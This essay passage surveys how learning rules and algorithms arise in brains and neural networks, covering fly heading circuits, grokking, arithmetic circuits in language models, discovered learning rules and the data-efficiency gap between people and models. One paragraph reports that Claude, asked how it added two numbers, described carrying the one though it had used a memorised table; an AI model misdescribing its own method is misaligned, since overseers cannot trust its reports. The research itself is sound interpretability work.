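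The formula looks simple, but its coefficients for the different types of connection can hold a good deal of information about the task. This explains why the evolved rules learned within 100 trials what took gradient descent about half a million. Evolution had already tested about 600,000 candidates on up to 400 trials each, or about 240 million trials in total. The comparison shows how an outer loop, in this case evolution, can store experience in a learning rule instead of in wiring. Ye and colleagues say it does not show that their rules are better algorithms.

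### Why the true rule is hard to identify

Biologists call it degeneracy when many different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. Opportunistic tuning should lead to degeneracy because selection acts on how well an animal does. If a hundred rules work equally well, selection keeps whichever arises first. Different cell types could easily end up with different rules, and later changes would add to the mixture instead of replacing it.

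The searches found many rules that could work, but that doesn't mean the brain uses many of them. Evolution might have found one workable rule early and reused it everywhere, just as every known organism uses nearly the same genetic code. The tasks in these searches, such as keeping a network stable or noticing that a picture has changed, were also much easier than learning a language. A harder task would probably rule out most of the candidates, especially in a large network.

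Degeneracy also makes it harder for experimenters to identify the learning rule. If a neuron has two inputs that are always equally active, its response depends only on the sum of their weights, so weights of 1 and 0 produce the same activity as weights of 0.5 and 0.5. An experimenter who recorded only the neuron's activity could not tell a rule that concentrates strength in one synapse from a rule that shares it equally.

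Ramesh, Confavreux and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *Indistinguishable network dynamics can emerge from unalike plasticity rules*, using a simulated neuron that had three inputs and learned by Oja's rule. They trained one network to generate plasticity rules and another to distinguish the resulting activity from the original. After training, the generated rules produced activity that was statistically indistinguishable from that of Oja's rule, including on new data. However, the weights behaved differently and never settled on the pattern that Oja's rule produces. Giving the generated rules access to more information, such as the average strength of all the synapses, led to still other solutions.

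The journal *eLife* published this work as a reviewed preprint, and its editors called the method valuable but the evidence "incomplete" because the study tested only one original rule. As Ramesh and colleagues point out, the basic difficulty probably gets worse in real brains, because experimenters can record far fewer neurons than there are synapses to explain.

A study by Daniel Yamins and colleagues at Stanford had a more encouraging result. They trained 1,056 artificial networks with different kinds of learning rule and could identify which kind each network had used from the activity of a sample of its units over time. The two results are compatible because choosing among a few known candidates is much easier than excluding every rule that anyone might invent, and the brain's rule may not be among the candidates.

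### One computation or a patchwork

Many different local rules could still carry out a single computation. Researchers have found several ways to approximate backpropagation with local signals. Predictive coding can come very close to the same gradients. Yoshua Bengio's equilibrium propagation recovers them by letting a network settle, nudging its output toward the right answer and comparing the two states. Pieter Roelfsema's team combined a broadcast dopamine signal with feedback from attention, which marks the neurons responsible for an action, and derived essentially the same equation as backpropagation. Their networks learned only two to three times more slowly than with backpropagation. If different brain circuits evolved different methods, their learning rules would look like a patchwork, even though they would all change synapses in much the same direction.

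Rules that look different may also come from the same mechanism. Ebner, Clopath and colleagues (2019) argued for this in *Unifying Long-Term Plasticity Rules for Excitatory Synapses by Modeling Dendrites*, using a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron. The findings of Wright and colleagues could fit such an account if every synapse strengthens when it is active and the voltage around it is high. Near the cell body, the neuron's own spikes would raise the voltage. In the apical dendrites, which are more isolated, raising it might take a group of neighbouring synapses active together. The same mechanism would then produce Hebb's rule near the cell body and clustering in the apical dendrites.

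But synapses that share a mechanism may not all serve one scheme. Any rule that reliably improves behaviour by small steps has to correlate with the gradient, so finding such a correlation on average would not show that they do. A better experiment would predict how individual synapses should change. It could combine Francioni's brain-computer interface, which determines which neurons should become more active, with Wright's imaging of single synapses, which shows what happens to those neurons' inputs.

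A single fibre may excite both a plus neuron and a minus neuron while the mouse works on the task. Strengthening its synapse on the plus neuron would directly improve the mouse's performance, while strengthening the one on the minus neuron would directly worsen it. If one scheme for reducing error controls learning, the two synapses should change in opposite directions, on both apical and basal dendrites. The changes should reverse if the researchers then swapped the two neurons' roles. Blocking the dendritic teaching signal should stop these changes in both types of dendrite. If learning is instead a patchwork, some synapses would keep following the activity of their neighbours whatever the neuron's role.

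The experiment would have to account for indirect effects, because the chosen neurons also influence each other through the rest of the network. Researchers would also need to repeat it in other regions, because the cortex could use a single scheme while the striatum or cerebellum uses a different one. Synapses that don't adjust to the task might serve another objective, such as predicting what the mouse will see next. Researchers could test this by changing what is predictable on the screen while keeping the reward the same, and checking whether those synapses change in response.

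## Whether blind tuning can produce algorithms

If blind tuning could produce only improvised solutions, neither brains nor trained networks would contain algorithms. Researchers can now check both for algorithms, because they have mapped some animal circuits neuron by neuron and traced how some trained networks calculate.

### The fly's compass

A fruit fly keeps track of which way it is facing even in the dark, when it has only its own turns to go by. Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, worked out how, using flies that walked on a floating ball while microscopes and electrodes recorded from their brains. Two kinds of neuron do most of the work. Compass neurons reach into a ring-shaped structure, where each covers one of 16 wedges. At any moment the active ones form a single bump on the ring, and the bump's position represents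 the fly's heading. Shift neurons pick up the compass neurons' signals in a second structure and return them to the ring slightly to one side of where they started. Those on the left of the brain shift the signal clockwise, and those on the right shift it counterclockwise. A left turn works like this:

1. Before the turn, compass neurons with similar headings excite one another and inhibit the rest, so the bump holds its place without any outside signal.
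2. The bump also drives shift neurons on both sides of the brain, and their opposite pulls balance.
3. As the fly turns left, the shift neurons on the left become more active and those on the right become less active.
4. The left ones excite the compass neurons just clockwise of the bump, and the bump moves there.
5. When the turn ends, the two sides balance again and the bump stays in its new position.

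The bump moves clockwise as the fly turns counterclockwise, just as a compass needle seems to swing when you turn while holding it. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* describes how the bump moves one step. Of the two shift neurons at position 5, one sends its signals to position 4 and the other to position 6, so boosting either neuron moves the bump to the position that neuron signals.

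Turner-Evans and colleagues inferred this arrangement from the shapes of the neurons and then tested it. In recordings, 12 shift neurons fired on average 5.6 more times per second during fast turns in their preferred direction than during fast turns the other way. In 2021, *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, a far more complete wiring map, confirmed the displaced loops synapse by synapse. Compass and shift neurons connect so densely that a program that arranged them only by their connections placed them in a ring.

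Theorists had proposed rings of this kind decades before anyone saw one. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, write the strength of the connection from neuron *k* to neuron *j* as

*J*ᵢ + *J*ₑ cos(θⱼ − θₖ) + *v* sin(θⱼ − θₖ)

Here θ is the heading a neuron prefers, *J*ₑ sets the excitation between neighbours, *J*ᵢ is a negative number that inhibits the whole ring, and *v* is the speed of the turn. When the fly isn't turning, the cosine makes each neuron push hardest on neurons that share its heading. During a turn, the sine term shifts the point of strongest push sideways by an angle whose tangent is *v*/*J*ₑ, so the bump keeps moving around the ring. If *J*ₑ is 4 and *v* is 1, the angle is 14 degrees. This rule is an explicit algorithm because it is compact and explains why the fly keeps its bearings.

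The circuit still needs careful tuning. In a ring with few neurons, the bump normally drifts toward a few favoured positions, but Noorman and colleagues saw no sign of this drift in several flies. They proved that a ring of *N* neurons can hold the bump anywhere if *J*ₑ takes one of *N* − 3 exact values, which for six neurons are 12, 4 and 2.4. At other values the bump drifts. The fly therefore has both a one-line rule and connection strengths that selection or experience had to set precisely. Part of the circuit certainly learns, because synapses from visual neurons change within minutes to tie the bump to landmarks.

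Other animals, including monarch butterflies and rodents, have similar compasses, according to *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, add that artificial networks trained to track their position from their own movements develop the same kind of circuit. Natural selection and gradient descent probably reach the same solution largely because of the nature of the problem. But keeping a heading is easy, because it only requires adding up turns. Whittington and Dorrell acknowledge that in vision, for example, nobody knows what the algorithm is, or often even what the task is.

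### A network that learned to add by rotating

The clearest case in an artificial network is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023). They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. On such a clock, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than a full turn. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol and trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all the others correctly too, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

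By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. It uses five circles, and on one of them the number *n* becomes *n* × 14/113 of a full turn. The sum then works out as follows:

1. The number 55 becomes 770/113 turns. Without the six complete turns, that leaves 92/113.
2. The number 71 becomes 994/113 turns, which leaves 90/113.
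3. Together they make 182/113 turns, which leaves 69/113.
4. The number 13 also becomes 182/113 turns, or 69/113, so it matches the sum exactly.

The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them using the standard trigonometric identity cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum, so a perfect match scores 1.

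One circle isn't enough, because on this one the wrong answers 5 and 21 miss by only 1/113 of a turn and score 0.998. The other four circles use 35, 41, 42 and 52 in place of 14, which puts different numbers next to each other. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5, while 5 and 21 score only 1.4 and no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing frequencies from the network. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed the other 95 per cent. Their formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs. A network can therefore find a useful circle for itself, which the sine-wave experiments left open. The circle explains the network's success, so the network is doing more than interpolating.

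The rotation method had been developing gradually before the sudden improvement in test performance, while the memorised answers were still in place. Performance jumped as weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step, removed those answers.

### Arithmetic in language models

This network only did modular addition. A language model picks up arithmetic while learning to predict text of every kind, and early studies found that its methods are much less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics", partial rules that each make some answers more likely. One neuron in a Llama 3 model responds to subtractions whose results lie between 150 and 180 and makes answers in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to features such as an even first number.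 No single rule picks out 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but the rules together do.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types of this kind. Disabling one type lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to from 95 per cent to an average of 66 per cent. Accuracy did not fall further because other types still supported the right answer. The researchers also examined copies of one model saved during training. They found that the heuristics had accumulated steadily, with no sign that these had replaced an earlier method or were later replaced by another.

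In 2025 Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses a memorised table to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough estimate is enough to identify the sum as 95. Each pathway is a heuristic, but together they form a procedure that anyone could follow.

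Claude used the same table in text that contained no sums. When it completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal, it had to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, to predict the year of publication. The researchers replaced the table entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. When they asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, though it had used the table, so a system's description of its own method is poor evidence of how it works.

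In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found a more orderly mechanism in Llama 3.1, a close relative of one of the models Nikankin's team had studied. For example, when asked which month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It represents the months in a circle but doesn't rotate around it to find the answer, as Nanda's network would. It uses the same 28 neurons to add months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers.

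Those neurons fall into clusters, each tracking the sum on a cycle of a particular length, such as 2, 5 or 10. A sum that is even and leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 must end in 4. Longer cycles help distinguish 14 from 24 or 64. To test this account, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the model's internal state from the question about August into an unrelated addition problem, and the model tended to output 14. Sometimes it output 114, perhaps because sums of months never need a hundreds digit and the copied state didn't include one.

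The two Llama studies agree more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers is one of Nikankin's heuristics and also part of a cycle of length 2. Nikankin's team accepted that cycles play a part, but only a part, and the newer results don't show that the 28 neurons produce the answer alone. Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the signals tenfold to steer the model's answers through the cycles, which suggests that other parts of the network also influence the answer.

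Researchers can also easily mistake a pattern in a network for an algorithm. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found cycles of length 2, 5 and 10 in the number representations of every language model they examined. The same cycles appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, so finding them doesn't show that a model calculates. A better test is whether a simple classifier can read a number's last digit from the model's representation. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An older type of network, trained on the same text, scored about 0, although its cycle of length 10 was stronger than the transformer's.

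In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that language models generally work through many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality, and that several different combinations of these may be enough for a task. They compare a model to a jury whose members reason in different ways, some well and some badly, but must give one verdict. A model can therefore calculate correctly and still give a wrong answer. Feucht and colleagues found an example of this in Llama's wrong answers to questions such as "twenty months after October". In 63 per cent of their tests on such failures, the model had computed the right sum, in this case 30, but failed to turn it into a month.

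Whether such a system contains an algorithm depends on which part you describe. The 28 neurons carry out a short procedure that explains much of what the model gets right, but the whole model cannot be described as briefly because it uses overlapping methods and makes errors when converting sums to months.

### What favours a rule over a list

Pressure to be compact is the best-supported reason for a network to find a general rule. In Nanda's experiments, grokking did not occur without regularisation such as weight decay. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the leading explanation, in which two circuits compete inside the network. A circuit that memorises needs more weight for every new example, while one that rotates needs the same weight however many examples there are. With enough examples, the rotating circuit needs less weight than the memorising one, so weight decay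 favours it.

This explanation correctly predicted an effect that nobody had yet seen. If a network that has learned the rule continues training on a much smaller set of examples, memorising once again becomes more efficient than using the rule, so the network should lose the rule. Researchers tried this in 2023 and found the predicted loss.

The range of training data also matters. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) measured how long small networks took to find the general solution. Doubling the proportion of possible examples in the training set made the networks about four times faster, and doubling the weight decay made them about 1.6 times faster. Larger networks were no faster than smaller ones.

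But more data doesn't always help. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), networks learning an algorithmic task reached high accuracy on new cases fastest with a medium-sized training set, and took longer with larger ones. Too much pressure on networks to be compact can also do harm. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) trained networks to generate examples that follow a hidden rule, and very strong weight decay prevented some from learning the rule within the time allowed.

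The effect of longer training depends on the task. Nanda's network memorised first and found the rule later, so stopping early would have left it with only memorised answers. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, successful networks learned the rule first and began to reproduce their training examples only late in training. Stopping before then would have prevented the memorisation.

Some tasks also allow fewer methods than others. Fu and colleagues trained models on addition alone. When the numbers were so long that the model processed them in several pieces, it had to solve a clock-style addition for each piece, and it developed circular representations. When each number was a single piece, several ways of adding worked, and whether the model developed circular representations depended on the training method.

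This may explain why arithmetic in language models stayed so untidy. Sums are a tiny part of their training text, and a rule of thumb that is usually right leaves little error for training to correct. The models in these studies are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Stronger models can write out a long calculation step by step, so at least part of the algorithm is in the text they produce.

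### How a few constraints narrow the choice

Brains also have a penalty on complexity, because spikes and strong connections use energy. Whittington and Dorrell argue that a few such constraints, combined with the task and the general design of a neural network, largely determine which algorithm a brain learns. The two they emphasise are that energy is limited and that a neuron can't fire at a negative rate.

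A small calculation shows how these constraints affect individual neurons. Suppose two neurons have to represent two independent quantities, *x* and *y*, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each neuron could carry one quantity, or one neuron could carry (*x* + *y*)/√2 and the other (*x* − *y*)/√2. Both options hold the same information. But firing rates can't be negative, so each neuron needs a constant added to its signal. That constant must be at least 1 for an unmixed neuron and √2 for a mixed one, whose signal can fall to −√2.

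If energy use grows with the square of the firing rate, each neuron's average energy use is the variance of its signal, 1/3, plus the square of the constant. This is 1.33 for an unmixed neuron and 2.33 for a mixed one. Mixing uses 75 per cent more energy, so a brain under pressure to save energy should end up with neurons that each represent one quantity. The saving depends on the two quantities varying independently over a roughly square range. If they varied over a circular range instead, mixing would use no extra energy.

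Whittington and Dorrell use another example, based on work by Devon Jarvis and colleagues, to show that cost can change the algorithm as well as how neurons represent information. A network has to sort four points into two classes. Two coordinates place the points at the corners of a square, with opposite corners in the same class, so no straight line separates the classes. A third coordinate separates them on its own, by a distance Δ. When Δ is large, the network learns to classify the points by the third coordinate, using two neurons. When Δ is small, it uses four neurons, one for each point.

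Jarvis and colleagues explained this as a race between two methods that a network learns at different speeds. Whittington and Dorrell show that pressure to save energy is enough to produce the same result. A network needs large weights to magnify a tiny difference, and when the difference is below a certain size, treating every point separately uses less energy. The same pressure can therefore favour a shared rule in one situation and a list in another.

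Whittington and Dorrell suspect that many other biological details, including the rules by which synapses change, matter less to the choice of algorithm. If they are right, a brain with a mix of learning rules could still arrive at the same algorithms as a brain with a single rule, because the task and the costs would be the same. They call their thesis "a long way from substantiated". Most of their evidence comes from navigation and short-term memory, where the tasks are unusually well defined.

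### Whether search can find a learning rule

The algorithms discussed so far are ways of doing a task. A learning rule is another kind of algorithm, and Byrnes has argued that engineers are unlikely to find a good one by automated search. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he said that people had directly invented every well-known learning algorithm, and he expected them to invent the one behind general intelligence too.

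Byrnes reasoned that search suits programs that run quickly and are too complicated to design by hand, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, he said, can take weeks to run, so trying out millions of them takes a lot of computation, and they rest on a few simple principles that people can work out. He knew of experiments in which computers had improved learning algorithms, but he thought the computers had only adjusted settings within a human design, and that any exceptions had not produced state-of-the-art results.

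Real and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that an evolutionary search could arrive at backpropagation, but people had known that method for decades. A harder test of Byrnes's claim came in October 2025, when Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a machine-discovered reinforcement learning rule in *Nature*. The rule was a neural network, and many copies of a game-playing agent used it to learn at the same time. It took in each agent's actions, predictions and rewards, then set targets for what the agent should do and predict next. The researchers calculated how changes to the rule would affect the agents' later rewards, and adjusted it by gradient descent.

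The rule found by searching on 57 Atari games beat every human-designed rule on that standard benchmark, including the one used by DeepMind's own MuZero. It also did well on games not used in the search. The search took about 600 million steps of play per game, or roughly three ordinary training runs, so the heavy computation that Byrnes expected was not a serious obstacle in this case.

People still designed much of it. They chose reward as the goal and gradient descent to update each agent, designed the networks, and specified how an agent's outputs should move toward their targets. They also fixed the meaning of some of an agent's predictions in advance, such as the future reward to expect from an action. The search determined what the other predictions meant and how to use them for learning, which is more than adjusting a few settings. Byrnes's remark about state-of-the-art results is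 so out of date, but his larger forecast is about general intelligence, which covers far more than video games.

The discovered rule is also hard to state. The researchers found that some of its invented predictions changed sharply just before important events such as rewards, and that it used later predictions to correct earlier ones, a technique people had devised long before. But the full rule exists only as a network's weights. Search can thus produce a learning procedure that works well without being an explicit algorithm.

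### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can learn from examples in their prompts, and people designed even less of this kind of learning. If a prompt contains a few words with their translations into an invented language, a model can often continue the pattern, although its weights don't change. Nobody programmed a procedure for this; the ability came from training the model to predict text.

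In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed how a transformer could do it. Transformers use a mechanism called attention, in which the current item compares itself with earlier ones and draws information from each according to how well they match. They proved that a simplified form of attention can carry out a step of gradient descent. Suppose a prompt shows that 1 goes with 2 and 2 goes with 4, and then asks what goes with 3. The two methods work like this:

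- Gradient descent starts with a weight of 0 and half the total squared error as the objective. The slope is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. With a step size of 0.2, the weight becomes 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6.
- Attention multiplies the new input by each earlier one, which gives 3 and 6. It uses these to weight the earlier outputs, 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and scales the total by 0.2. The prediction is again 6.

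The second calculation never stores a weight of 2, but it reaches the same answer by the same arithmetic in a different order. When von Oswald and colleagues used gradient descent to train small transformers on many problems like this, the networks learned to run gradient descent internally and closely matched its solution.

In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues varied the number of distinct problems of this kind on which they trained transformers, and found the same distinction between a rule and a list. A network trained on few problems in effect recognised which familiar one it was facing, while a network trained on enough of them behaved as if it had a general method and could solve problems unlike those it had trained on.

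In these small experiments, researchers wrote the problems, and the networks had little to do except learn from examples. For large language models, people supplied only the transformer design, the training method and the text, and the ability to learn from a prompt emerged during training. It is much less certain that this ability works by gradient descent in a large model, because a model that contains several ways of adding could also contain several ways of learning.

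Byrnes had already considered this case. He accepted that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, learns "in a sense" as information passes through its 96 layers, and that an automated search had produced this ability. He didn't count it because he thought it was the wrong kind of learning for general intelligence, which in his view has to keep building on what it has learned. What a model picks up from a prompt disappears with the prompt unless something saves it. That is a reasonable objection to treating learning from a prompt as a complete substitute for learning that changes the weights, but Byrnes still concedes that blind tuning can produce a learning algorithm that nobody designed.

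## Why people need less data than AI systems

A child learns to talk from far less language than engineers use to train a chatbot. Evolution may have found a learning algorithm that gets more out of each example than backpropagation does. Or people may learn from each example about as well as networks do but start with better priors, partly inherited and partly built up earlier in life. If the brain's algorithm is better, engineers still have something important to discover, but if only its priors are better, ordinary training might catch up once networks are given similar ones.

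### The size of the gap

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. Sixteen waking hours a day for 18 years would give 210 million. Patel puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Counting each word as one token gives these ratios:

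| Training data | Multiple of a person's 200 million |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens | 50,000 |
| 40 trillion | 200,000 |
| 100 trillion | 500,000 |
| 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |

Patel calls the difference close to a million-fold, which fits only the upper end of the range. Among models with published figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times what a person gets, and its Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion, 200,000 times what a person gets. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, or about 10 billion tokens at four characters per token, which is only 50 times what a person gets.

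These ratios compare how much data people and models receive, without accounting for how much they learn from it. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the independent writer Gwern points out that even a poor language model knows about more subjects than any one person, so some of the extra data goes toward covering more subjects. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and nobody has measured it for a person and a model across everything both can do.

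Patel says a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that even counting 16 years of earlier experience, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driving system switched on. At 30 miles an hour, that is 330 million hours, or about 3,600 times a 16-year-old's waking life. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles by themselves, which at the same speed is only about 70 times a 16-year-old's waking life, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

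### What evolution could have supplied

Zador's view implies that evolution did the missing training. But the genome can't hold a trained model's weights, so Patel thinks that evolution found good objectives and settings for learning, and that the equivalent of training still happens within each lifetime.

Even so, a prior can save a lot of data without taking up much space. Suppose a network has to recognise an edge at any of 10,000 positions in an image. If it learns each position separately, it needs examples at all of them. A convolutional network uses the same filter everywhere, so an example at one position also improves recognition at the others. Sharing the filter takes a line or two of code and could cut the number of examples needed by up to 10,000-fold. The genome's size limits how many facts people can inherit, but it doesn't similarly limit how much data their inheritance can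 save.

A 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that a network can gain a useful prior even from data that contains no facts about the world. Before teaching a transformer language, they trained it on about 160 million tokens from cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a simple local rule. Each sequence followed a different random rule, so the network could predict what came next only by working out the rule from the earlier part of the sequence. The researchers left out sequences that were too regular or too chaotic.

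The network then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from random weights. Starting instead with ten times as many tokens of web text helped less. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the weights of the attention layers, which suggests that the network had acquired a general ability to find rules in context. Evolution could have given brains a similar ability, but a 1.6-fold gain is tiny compared with a 50,000-fold gap.

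Patel has another objection to the evolutionary explanation. Even after general training, a model seems to need the work of hundreds of human experts to learn each extra skill, whereas an educated adult doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. Reinforcement learning may also have the model attempt a single problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice.

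This comparison is fairer because both the person and the model start with broad general knowledge. But it leaves out learning from prompts, where one example is often enough for a model to learn a new notation. Models' inefficiency is clearest when learning has to change their weights.

### Sensory experience

Children also see, hear and touch things, and words are a small part of what reaches their brains. By one estimate, the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over a child's first 12 years. At about four bits per token, a leading model's 40 trillion tokens of text contain 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so by this count a child gets 15 times as much data.

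Gwern considers the raw count meaningless because most of what people see is repetition. Someone sitting in front of a computer gets almost the same image every second. Patel estimates that people take in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens through all their senses by adulthood. A hundred billion would be about 260 tokens per waking second, roughly one image a second in the compressed form that some vision models use. That total would reduce the gap to between 100-fold and 2,000-fold for models trained on 10 to 200 trillion tokens.

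Byrnes estimates from memory that vision makes up more than 99 per cent of the sensory data reaching the brain. Yet people who are blind from birth, and people who are both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that need the missing sense. So most sensory data can't be essential to general intelligence. But blind children still handle objects, move around and talk with people, and the small amount of data they get this way may matter a great deal. Byrnes adds that a fair comparison would also count the images and video used to train the models.

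Children may also need less data because they choose what to look at and can ask questions. In theory, a learner that picks its own examples can need far fewer of them. Gwern doubts that this explains much, because children watch the same video hundreds of times and explore new games largely at random. This evidence is mostly everyday observation, and children may still learn something from the repeats.

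### What players bring to a new game

Adults learn new tasks quickly partly because they have already learned so much. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured this by removing familiar cues from a simple game they built. In the game, a character climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, picks up a key and reaches a door. Players got no instructions. The researchers changed how the game looked but kept its layout, rules and shortest solution the same, and recruited 120 new people online for each version.

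| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as enemies that look like coins | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders match | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks are hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
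| All these object cues are hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many players quit that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. If those who quit were slower than average, 20 minutes understates the difficulty.

To check whether the changes had simply made the screen harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a learning program on similar changes to a smaller game, since the original was too hard for it. The program had no knowledge of keys or ladders, and hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces were usable made no significant difference to it. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional design relies on that similarity. This is good evidence that people slowed down because they could no longer use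 their knowledge.

Knowledge explains only part of the difference in this experiment. The program needed about 4 million actions to finish the small game, while people needed 3,000 with the original pictures and 6,500 with uninformative ones. Removing the visual cues reduced people's advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. But players without useful pictures still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals. The researchers also made a version of the large game with every object cue hidden, gravity reversed and the keys scrambled. Although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times, they found this one extremely hard.

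The results don't show how much of this knowledge is inherited. Dubey and colleagues noticed that players did worst without the cues that correspond to what infants grasp earliest. Babies have a basic notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but take about 18 months to tell a safe step from a cliff. This early learning is consistent with an inherited prior, but a fast learner could also acquire the most useful ideas first.

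Priors can also hurt performance. In another small game, with a robot and a princess, 30 people went straight to the princess. This ended the game before they could find rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. People's sample efficiency depends partly on new tasks resembling the world they know.

### How much data a larger network would save

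Patel puts the largest current models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, meaning weights and other adjustable numbers, compared with the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Larger models generally learn more from each token, so perhaps people need less data because their brains are bigger. A formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, gives a way to estimate the effect. They fitted the loss of a language model, its average error in predicting text, as

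*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants fitted to experiments. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. A model is compute-optimal if no other choice of *N* and *D* would give a lower loss for the same computation.

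The question is how much less data such a model would need if it had unlimited parameters:

1. Call the loss due to limited size *x* = *A*/*N*^*a*, and the loss due to limited data *y* = *B*/*D*^*b*.
2. Increasing *N* by a small percentage lowers *x* by *a* times that percentage. To keep the computation the same, *D* must fall by the same percentage, which raises *y* by *b* times that percentage.
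3. At the optimum these effects cancel, so *ax* = *by*, or *x* = (*b*/*a*)*y*.
4. With unlimited parameters, *x* is zero. The loss stays the same if the data term grows from *y* to *x* + *y*, which is (1 + *b*/*a*)*y*.
5. Dividing the data by *r* multiplies the data term by *r*^*b*. Setting *r*^*b* equal to 1 + *b*/*a* gives *r* = (1 + *b*/*a*)^(1/*b*).

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the same optimum with calculus. With Hoffmann's published values, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28, the reduction in data is 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5-fold. Patel rounds this to ten.

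Hoffmann's constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from a published graph and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published values less accurate. Their exponents are *a* = 0.3478 and *b* = 0.3658, which give a saving of 2.05^(1/0.3658), or 7.1-fold. A separate fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) set both exponents to 0.353 and also gives a 7.1-fold saving.

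Hoffmann's team used its results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, limited size adds 0.081 to Chinchilla's loss and limited data adds 0.075. A model with unlimited parameters would match Chinchilla's loss with a data term of 0.157, which would take about 190 billion tokens. That is 7.4 times less data, slightly more than 7.1 because Chinchilla isn't exactly at the formula's optimum.

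If the formula holds, size can't explain most of a 50,000-fold gap, since dividing by 7.1 still leaves a gap of about 7,000-fold. Patel concludes that humans are on a different scaling curve from current models. The argument is weaker if sensory data is counted, because the gap is then smaller. It also applies only to compute-optimal models. Companies often train small models on far more data than is compute-optimal because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a reduction in data of about 170-fold.

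### Extending the formula to brains

The experiments behind the formula trained models with 70 million to about 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. If a synapse counts as one parameter, a brain is about 6,000 times larger than the largest of those models. Its 200 million words, about two per million synapses, are one twenty-fifth the size of the smallest training set.

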